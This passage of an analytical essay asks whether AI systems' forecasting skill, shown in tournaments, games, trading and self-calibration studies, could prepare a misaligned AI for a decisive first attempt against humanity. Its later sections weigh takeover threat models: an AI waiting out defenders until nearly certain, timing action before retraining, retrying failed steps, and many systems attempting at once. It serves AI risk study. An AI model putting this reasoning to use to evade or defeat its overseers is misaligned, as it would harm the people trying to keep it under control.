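The success rates imply that the results of a founder's successive companies are only weakly correlated, at about 0.09. A single question in a forecasting tournament is about as informative, with a reliability of roughly 0.04 to 0.09. By the Spearman–Brown formula, founders would need about ten companies each before differences in skill accounted for half of the variation in their records. The founders in the study started their second company more than five years after their first, so ten companies would take about half a century, while a forecaster can build an equally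 informative record in one season.

This rough calculation assumes that the whole correlation comes from skill. Gompers and colleagues tested several other explanations, starting with timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The researchers split each founder's first result into a part explained by the success rate in that industry and year, and a part that reflected doing better or worse than similar companies. Both parts predicted later success. Founders whose first company was in the top quarter for timing had at least a 30.5% chance of succeeding the next time, and those in the bottom quarter had at most a 23.7% chance. The corresponding figures for performance relative to similar companies were 30.5% and 23.4%.

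Gompers and colleagues argue that good timing is a skill, because founders who had once chosen a good industry and year tended to do so again. But this pattern almost disappeared when they adjusted for the industry and year of the new company. About 60% of the repeat founders stayed in the same industry, so some may simply have worked in a field that boomed for a long time. Similarly, a forecaster can look skilled because they hold a belief that suits the period.

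Reputation is another explanation. Customers, employees and investors may prefer to work with someone who has already succeeded, which would help the founder's next company even if the first success was luck. The researchers found some evidence for this. Founders whose first company was well timed later ran companies that did better than similar ones, but founders whose first company did better than similar ones did not later show better timing. If one general ability produced both good timing and better performance, each should have predicted the other. The researchers think it more likely that a well-timed success attracts better staff and customers.

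They also compared founders whose investors had more or less experience. The table shows a company's estimated chance of success at the 25th and 75th percentiles of investor experience.

| Founders | Less experienced investors | More experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| First-time | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Previously failed | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Previously succeeded | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Experienced investors helped first-time founders a lot but barely helped those who had already succeeded. The successful founders may have needed less help because they were skilled, or because their reputation already attracted what an experienced investor would have provided, and the results fit both explanations.

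Wealth is a less likely explanation. Founders made rich by an earlier success could have paid their own costs and waited longer before taking outside money, but they took it when their companies were younger. The study also includes only founders who persuaded investors to back them. Those who failed and still raised money again had presumably impressed investors in other ways, so the gap between good and bad founders in general may be wider than these eight percentage points.

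Later findings are mixed. *Returns of Firms Founded by Serial Entrepreneurs* (Pang and Levinson, 2023) found that previously successful founders did better with their second company than people who founded only one, and that good timing did not fully explain the difference. *From Past Ventures to Present Success* (Rai, 2026) found more evidence of learning. In companies with three founders, each additional earlier venture raised revenue by about 10%, up to a point.

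De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Firm Performance on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, used Portuguese records of nearly all private firms with employees from 1986 to 2017. People who at some point owned two or more firms at once were about three times as likely as other owners to have a young, fast-growing firm. Their later firms were about a quarter larger than their first, which suggests some learning, but their first firms already did better than other people's. The owners' personal characteristics, mainly education and earlier wages, explained 27–43% of their advantage. Lower debt explained 20–50% of their firms' advantage in growth and survival.

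This comparison favours the owners of several firms, because someone whose first firm collapses is unlikely to run two at once. People who owned one business, stopped, and later owned another come closer to repeated one-off trials. Their firms did about as well as those of people who only ever owned one.

The magazine Entrepreneur likewise cites British, Norwegian and American studies that found no difference between experienced founders and beginners. These findings don't necessarily contradict Gompers and colleagues, who found an advantage only among founders who had already succeeded. *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs* reviews the continuing debate over whether repeat founders do well because of what they learned or because they were capable from the start.

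The founders' records give premise 3 some indirect support, since a tendency to succeed seems to carry over from one large venture to another. But the records don't show that good forecasters make good founders. To test that, researchers would have to give founders a forecasting test before they started their companies, then compare the scores with how the companies did.

### Forecasting what an action would cause

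A founder deciding whether to launch a company needs to know what effects that would have. Alexander distinguishes two kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. A causal forecast estimates how much the election result would change the chance of a crash. The two differ if something else affects both events. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, bad economic news may follow Democratic wins more often than Republican ones, even if the winner has no effect on the economy.

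The same problem arises when people use past actions to judge a new one. Suppose that in 100 military stand-offs, the enemy is weak in half and strong in half. An attack succeeds 80% of the time against a weak enemy and 20% of the time against a strong one. Commanders often know which they face, so they attack in 40 of the 50 weak cases and only 10 of the 50 strong ones. Of their 50 attacks, 34 (68%) succeed. But a government that orders an attack without knowing the enemy's strength has only a 50% chance of success. If success is 1 point better than not attacking and failure is 1.5 points worse, an attack is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 60%, so a forecaster who relies on the 68% will wrongly recommend attacking.

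About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually at this. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although the best systems now match superforecasters on ordinary ones. The institute is working on a new test.

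Conditional questions are also harder to learn from. If a government compares five options and chooses one, only the forecasts about that option can be scored. Outcome-based training could not use the forecasts about the other four, even though the decision depends on comparing all five. Similarly, prediction markets offer few conditional questions because they have to refund every bet if the condition is not met.

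AI systems could get closer to a causal forecast by splitting a question into many branches. A forecaster might ask about the economy under each party while holding fixed whether there is a war, whether prices are already rising, and so on. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for a machine. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but of no studies testing how well it works. The method can account only for variables that someone thinks to include, so in the military example it would fail if nobody recorded what the commanders knew.

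The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build and run rival states. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. By replaying a position many times with and without an attack, they can measure how much the attack changes the chance of winning. They can also see the range of outcomes that might have followed, which is impossible for a real election or war.

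Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. The game can at least show whether a system confuses correlation with cause. A good result would be less informative about a decisive act, because *Freeciv* has fixed rules and known options, whereas a real opponent can do something that no rule covers.

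### Unfamiliar games

Researchers can test AI systems on taking actions as well as on forecasting their results. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based visual games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

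The score depends on how efficiently a player acts. According to *Schema* (2026), each completed level earns a first-time human player's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21, or about 5%. The total can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player has completed.

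The low early scores were partly due to problems other than planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games with logic similar to five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five text versions. This suggests that some of the difficulty in the original games came from seeing and reasoning about space, although the text versions could not reproduce the original puzzles exactly.

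Memory also affected scores. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, scored poorly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of play. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that a system built around Claude Opus 5 had scored 100%, compared with 30% for the model alone.

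By September, the best scores were close to perfect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for games that the foundation keeps private. The table adds later results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, while the other setup also preserves its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning preserved |
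|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned its observations into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that ran on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs. The system did not train on the test games, so it could learn about them only while playing.

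In these games, AI systems did much of what forecasting leaves out. They worked out the goal, made a plan, carried it out and corrected it midway, in situations that were new to them. The results are good evidence that training on other tasks can prepare a system to act in an unfamiliar setting. They do not show that forecasting skill caused the systems' success, because the same models were also trained in programming, mathematics and much else.

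The games also don't test one-shot decisions, because a player learns the rules by acting, and a wrong guess usually adds only a few moves. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, so the player has already practised by the time it reaches the levels that count most. A closer test would let the system watch and plan without a time limit, then end the game at its first serious mistake.

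### Trading with real money

Prediction markets test whether a system can profit from its forecasts, which takes more than accuracy. Suppose a trader knows that an event has a 60% chance and can bet on it at even odds. If the trader starts with $100, stakes 20% of their current money on each of 100 such bets, and wins 60 of them, they end up with about $750. If they stake half of their current money each time, the same 60 wins and 40 losses leave them with about $3. The forecasts are equally good in both cases, but the bets in the second case are too large.

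*Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that one group of AI models, trading with real money between 9 February and 9 March 2026, lost 22.6% on average on the exchange Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. On Polymarket, the models chose their own bets from the whole exchange. This may have limited their losses by letting them look for good bets and avoid bad ones, though the exchanges differ in other ways and a month is a short trial. The study's newer models traded on both exchanges for only three days, with simulated money.

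Specialised systems have done far better. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of the forecasting company Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder was beating the stock market by 25%. The Kalshi profit is unlikely to be luck, because if every bet had been fair, the chance of multiplying the money about 57,000 times would have been at most 1 in 57,000. But if enough people had tried, one of them could still have done it by luck, and those who lost everything would have had less reason to talk about it at a conference.

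The advantage seems to come partly from speed and effort. A skilled person might take hours to find a mispriced market and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moved, while an AI can search hundreds of markets a week. But Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems had begun competing for the rest.

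Trading combines forecasting with some of the skills needed for acting, such as choosing opportunities, limiting risk and coping with rivals. Successful trading is evidence that forecasting skill can lead to successful action when the action is simple. But a trader can spread money over hundreds of small bets, so good judgments make up for individual mistakes. Someone who has to stake everything on one act can't do that, and usually has to bring about the event as well as predict it.

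### Predicting one's own success

An agent that wants to use the decision rule has to estimate its own chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well language models do this in three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then attempted the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family.

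The second experiment penalized failure. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting made money on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned about 50 cents per contract offered.

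Some models learned from the results of earlier contracts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. The models that improved had become more selective, but hardly any better at telling which tasks they could solve. Being selective helped only because they already had some ability to tell. Turning down contracts at random would have left their average profit at zero.

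All the models made roughly sensible decisions about which contracts to accept, given the probabilities they stated. Their mistakes came mainly from overestimating those probabilities. In this narrow setting, then, better forecasts should lead directly to better decisions, as premise 3 requires. Overconfidence would cost more at higher stakes. If failure cost $4 instead of $1, the threshold for accepting a contract would be 80%, and a model that estimated an 85% chance of success when its actual chance was 50% would lose an average of $1.50 per contract.

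The third experiment tested whether models could tell how well they were doing partway through a longer task. The researchers gave ten models about 500 software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on those they would fail. An agent like this would miss the chance to abandon a failing plan while the losses were still small.

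The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may estimate their own chances of success more accurately. The researchers also had to switch off the models' private reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chance of solving it. Outcome-based training might reduce the overconfidence, since training on forecasts made OpenForecaster better calibrated on quizzes it had not trained on, but Barkan and colleagues did not test models trained that way.

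### Proofs of open conjectures

AI systems have done things in mathematics that nobody had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected no matter which single link is removed, it contains a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is another example, and top forecasters had not expected it in 2026.

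These conjectures had no known proofs to practise on, so the models had to use what they had learned from other problems to produce something new. Every one of a proof's many steps has to be correct, so picking the right answer from a list would not have been enough. The ARC Prize organisers think such proofs draw on the same abilities as their games, including exploration, planning and memory. The proofs are therefore some of the best evidence that competence gained on many different problems can carry over to an unprecedented one.

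But little was lost when an attempt failed. If the loss from a failed attempt is a thousandth of the value of a proof, then under the decision rule a system should try whenever its chance of success is above about 0.1%. It can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. A decisive act with the same 1% chance allows no second attempt, so it has a 99% chance of failing.

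Mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it, so an AI system can discard its failed attempts and present only the one that worked. The planner of a surprise attack can check the fuel, distances and timetable beforehand, but can't be sure how the enemy will respond until the attack has begun.

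## Whether the mechanism could prepare an AI for a decisive first attempt

Some writers on AI risk think a system could succeed at a decisive act it had never practised, because other tasks would have taught it what it needed. Others think such acts depend on long-range plans, where extra intelligence helps little. Both sides made these arguments before most of the evidence on AI forecasting existed.

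### The case that competence carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list of dangers, he accepts that nobody could train a system on a very large task by letting it fail a million times, because the failures would cost too much and people would notice them. Any system capable of such a task would therefore have to apply its skill far outside the situations it was trained on.

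Yudkowsky expects this because of how training corrects mistakes. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. There is only one world to describe, so a correction made on one task tends to fit with what the system has learned from other tasks. He also thinks that good reasoning has a fairly simple core and that training on enough different tasks will find it.

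Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the claim more directly that year in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as the same arithmetic works for any kind of goods. A system might then need no specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans, for example, landed on the Moon without having evolved specifically to build rockets. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes the same point about astrophysics and abstract mathematics.

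Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on its website. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide intelligence into predicting and "steering", which means bringing about chosen outcomes. Systems with the same information should come to agree in their predictions as they improve, because predictions can be scored objectively. This isn't true of aims, but much of the skill of pursuing them is general, just as people can learn to drive without deciding where to go.

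They add that good prediction requires steering, because someone who wants to understand the world has to plan experiments and change course when one goes wrong. If so, training a system to predict would also teach it to plan, which would support premise 3. But training the forecasting system AlphaBet on outcomes only slightly improved its search for evidence, the part of forecasting that involves planning.

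Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution, stock markets and chess programs, not from forecasting tournaments. Tournament results do fit Soares's claim, because we would expect a single general factor across many kinds of question if different tasks taught the same lessons. But neither author draws this inference from the results.

The argument's main weakness is that training corrects only the beliefs it tests, so scores on ordinary questions can't directly correct a wrong belief about how a nuclear war would unfold. If good reasoning has a simple core, such a belief might conflict with well-tested beliefs about engineering or human behaviour, and a careful system could notice the conflict. Noticing such conflicts would not help with facts specific to the case, such as how a particular commander will react to an alarm.

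The Moon landing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Soares mentions critics who credit humanity's rise to culture, not the individual brain. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was cleverer. The landing's engineers also rehearsed nearly all of it. Apollo 11 landed on its first attempt in July 1969, but two months earlier Apollo 10 had flown to the Moon and taken its landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

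Critics still dispute the comparison with evolution, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists essays against it by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope. Much of the debate, which Byrnes reviews in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, is about whether an AI's goals would carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. Whether those abilities would be enough for a decisive first attempt is a separate question.

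### The case that foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but they doubt that it will gain a comparable advantage in long-range strategy. They argue that forecasts of any complicated system get worse as the time horizon grows, until even the best method does no better than a simple rule of thumb and more intelligence brings almost no benefit.

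They support this with Philip Tetlock's advice to aspiring superforecasters to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty and not waste time on those that are very easy or hopelessly unpredictable. They take only this advice from forecasting research, and no measurements.

In Tetlock's long-range data, experts on nuclear proliferation still beat simple rules 25 years ahead, but experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts. So someone planning a decisive act might be able to predict the engineering years ahead but not the politics.

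Barak and Edelman also use test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But company heads scored higher the larger their company, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. No leader in the data had superhuman abilities, so the scores can't show what such abilities would add.

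They argue that a system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions would hardly ever receive a reward to learn from if each action had a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. About 59% of attempts would get through five actions, but only one in 38,000 would get through a hundred. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can reset the real world.

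The problem shrinks quickly as systems become more reliable. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through all hundred actions. Trainers can also reward progress along the way if they can recognize it, but they often can't for a company strategy or a war.

A system might instead learn long-range strategy on the job, but Barak and Edelman expect this to add little. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a model trains on about a trillion. The model's training therefore equals 500,000 years of work (they write 5 million, apparently by mistake). If they are right, a system must get most of its competence for a decisive act from earlier training.

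One reader commented on the essay that an AI would need only one long-range plan with a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. But the AI would also have to recognise that plan before trying it, and the plan that looks best among many tends to be one whose chances the planner has overestimated. Another reader objected that scientists need long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. AI systems may have needed similar planning for the conjectures they proved in 2026, but Barak and Edelman can still count those proofs as successes of the kind they predicted, since a mathematician can check a finished proof on its own merits.

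### How much chaos limits a planner

Their claim about foresight depends partly on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until prediction becomes impossible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos severely limits how well any player, however intelligent, can perform at some tasks. Pinball is the standard example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only about four more bounces.

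Pinball players do not need to predict every bounce. *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that they improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table and practising where the ball is more predictable. A commenter objected that the unpredictability of a table with no player doesn't show a limit on skill. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

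The same post argues against the appeal to chaos because, if unpredictability made effective long-range planning impossible, people could not do it either. Showing that AI would gain little would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close to this about geopolitical forecasting, but no contest has yet settled whether they are right.

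Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is unusual in using tournament results to argue that AI could far exceed human foresight. He points out that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. If some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others, he reasons, ordinary human performance can't be close to the limit.

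This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people have already reached the limit, but some of Sotala's figures exaggerate the gap. He writes that superforecasters improved their Brier score from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 by the end of the second. The 0.07 matches their score in the last week before questions closed, when many answers were nearly certain. They scored 0.19 in the middle two weeks. He also repeats the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, but that claim did not hold up in a fairer comparison.

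Alexander also treats forecasting as evidence about AI in general. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that if AI levels off near the best human forecasters, the human level may be special, and AI may level off in persuasion and research too. If AI far surpasses those forecasters, he expects it to far surpass humans in persuasion and research as well. He thinks the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. Even a large AI lead in forecasting would not show how well a system could act against people trying to stop it.

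### When the opponent responds

In a tournament, the event rarely depends on the forecast. For example, Assad did not change his plans in response to a volunteer's forecast that he had a 75% chance of staying in power. By contrast, the target of a decisive act looks for the response that will do the most damage.

A good average can be very misleading when the defender can choose how to respond. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of working against each of nine possible defences and a 5% chance against a tenth. If the defender picks at random, the plan works 86% of the time. If the defender finds the tenth defence, the plan works 5% of the time. Training that rewards average success would favour this plan over one that works 80% of the time against every defence.

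MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system able to carry out long tasks would need strong general skills for anticipating and adapting to obstacles. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which immediately finds a new plan whenever an opponent blocks its current one. This shows that a machine can respond to an opponent extremely well, but Stockfish has complete information about the board and the legal moves, and its developers can run as many test games as they want.

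Warfare has fewer of these advantages. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as uncertain fields where the best moves still reliably improve the odds. They add that learning those moves takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. A poker player can get that practice from thousands of hands, while a general may fight only a few wars, each against a different enemy.

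An AI could get some of the missing practice by playing against copies of itself. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. The method works in Go because the simulated opponent follows the same rules as a real one. In a war game, the designers have to decide what the opponent can do, and the system can't prepare for a response they left out.

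Opponents may also have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-range plans should be compared with people assisted by other AI systems, rather than with people as they are now. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. If most of the useful work consists of tasks that someone can specify and check, the second firm would be nearly as capable as the first. An AI's advantage would then be smaller than its progress since the start of training suggests, because its opponents would have been improving too.

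### When every step has to work

A decisive act usually requires several things to go right. If it has five independent steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

An actor with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has a 35% chance of completing them all. To have a 90% chance of completing just five steps, the actor would need about a 98% chance at each.

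Small errors also accumulate. If a plan has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the plan has a 59% chance of success. An actor who thinks each step has a 96% chance will put the plan at 82%. If a failure loses four times what a success gains, the attempt is worthwhile only above 80%, so the actor will wrongly go ahead. On a single tournament question, the same six-point overestimate of a 90% chance would add less than 0.004 to the expected Brier score.

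Forecasters do use this kind of reasoning. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI for the chance that a new project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. It estimated 7% after listing four requirements, including a treatment that works against hundreds of viruses and people's willingness to use it for a mild illness. If the four were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 51% chance of being met. A system that can do this for a charity's plan could also do it for its own plan, although an unfamiliar plan may have a requirement that nobody has listed.

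The 59% figure assumes that the steps are independent and that any failure ends the attempt. If one underlying cause, such as the quality of the actor's information, made all five steps succeed or fail together, the chance would be 90%. If the actor can instead recover by retrying each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step has a 99% chance of success and the whole plan has a 95% chance.

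Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about engineering in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and then fix them, but space probe engineers can't easily do that, so they spend much longer getting the design right and equip the probes for remote operation. When designers can't tell which of several theories is true, they can sometimes build something that works under all of them. For example, engineers gave the first GPS satellites two clock settings, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not.

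These methods could raise a decisive act's chance of success well above 59%, but they work best when there is no opponent. A probe's second radio is as likely to work after the first fails as it was before, unless the same fault affects both. In a conflict, the first failed step may alert the defender, who can then block the second try and all the later steps.

### When failure is final

A forecaster can make up for a poor week over the rest of the season, but someone who fails at a decisive act gets no chance to improve their average, and the lesson may be useful only to others. Even a superb forecasting record is weak evidence of how the forecaster will do on the next question. Similarly, the outcome of a single act may still depend a lot on luck, even after a superb training record.

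An actor that can choose when to act can reduce the role of luck by waiting, and can use its forecasting skill to pick a good moment. MIRI expects an AI with goals opposed to people's to hold back until it is nearly certain of winning. Tournaments offer no equivalent choice, because organisers set the closing date.

Waiting for better odds makes sense only if the opportunity is likely enough to last. Suppose an act has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in two years. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, waiting gives a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% chance of success, so the actor should wait. If the yearly chance is 30%, waiting gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 44%, so acting now is better. An AI system's developer may replace or retrain it within months, and defenders may improve faster than it does.

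The actor also has to know when its odds have become good. Suppose it reassesses its chances every week and acts the first time its estimate exceeds 95%. It will tend to act in a week when random error has pushed the estimate up. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about their own success, and a system with that fault would act too soon.

The defenders may also be making their first attempt. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that operators used to safe systems would have no experience with dangerous ones, so their methods might fail. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's version of the problem as a gap between "before" and "after". People can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, but the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

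This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that only the attacker lacks practice. It does not show that the attacker would win, since inexperience on both sides doesn't by itself give the attacker an advantage. Inexperienced defenders are also harder to predict, because there is no record of how they behave in such a crisis. They may miss an obvious warning or shut everything down over a minor one.

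There may also be many actors, even if each has only one chance. If twenty AI systems each made one attempt with an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would probably be lower, because defenders would learn from each failure. Still, the danger to society isn't necessarily small just because any particular system would probably fail.

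### When training holds nothing similar

Tournament questions are unique but come in familiar types, whereas a decisive act may be of a type that was absent from a system's training. Learning theory's guarantees would then not apply.

One reply is that a novel act consists largely of ordinary parts. A system that has never carried out anything like the whole plan may still have had plenty of practice at writing programs, scheduling work and negotiating. This is how Apollo 11 could succeed at something nobody had done before. Research on experts gives the idea some support. Sotala describes firefighters who recognise most fires as a familiar type and act at once. When a rescue is unusual, they imagine how each way of attaching the harness would pull on the person, and use what they know from ordinary rescues to reject the dangerous ones.

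Firefighters can do this because they understand harnesses and bodies. Sotala also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who lists test pilots among the professions whose members become real experts and intelligence analysts among those whose members do not. Test pilots fly aircraft that nobody has flown before, so expertise is possible even in new situations. According to Shanteau, the analysts lack a repeated task and prompt feedback on whether they were right. Tournaments supplied the feedback, and some amateurs then forecast as well as the professionals. But neither tournaments nor AI training can give feedback on a kind of event that has not yet happened.

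The evidence from AI systems is mixed. Forecasting skill sometimes failed to carry over even from one question format to another, but other models mastered unfamiliar games and proved open conjectures. In the games and proofs, a system could discard bad ideas as it went along. A system preparing for a decisive act can do this with the separate parts of the act, but not with the way they combine when an opponent is fighting back.

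Simulation can help with combinations if the simulator gets the important features right. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems sometimes learn to control robots entirely in simulation, and argue that a clever enough reasoner can learn a great deal from data it already has. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested it on new observations in 1919. But Mercury had been following that orbit all along, so astronomers had already recorded the evidence he needed. Before a first attempt against a particular opponent, the existing records may not contain the information a system needs, however well it analyzes them.

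### Judgment, execution and success

Training on many different tasks could make an AI better at judging when to act, better at carrying out a plan, or likely to succeed at a decisive act. Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for the others.

The forecasting results bear most directly on judgment. A system with good judgment might decide not to act. If it attempts only acts it gives at least an 80% chance of success, and its estimates for such acts are well calibrated, it may go for years without trying anything. When it does try, it will succeed at least 80% of the time. Better judgment could therefore make attempts rarer and more dangerous without making the system better at carrying them out. Defenders who had seen only clumsy failures by overconfident systems would have learned little about what to expect from a well-calibrated one.

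Execution can improve a great deal and still not be good enough to justify an attempt. Suppose training raises the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 70% to 90%. The chance of completing the whole plan then rises from 17% to 59%. If an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%, a system with good judgment would decline both before and after the training.

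A system's chance of success also depends on its opponent and the situation. According to Lawfare's review of the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, because careful play always secures at least a draw. But he expects people to lose in complicated domains they understand poorly, such as the human mind.
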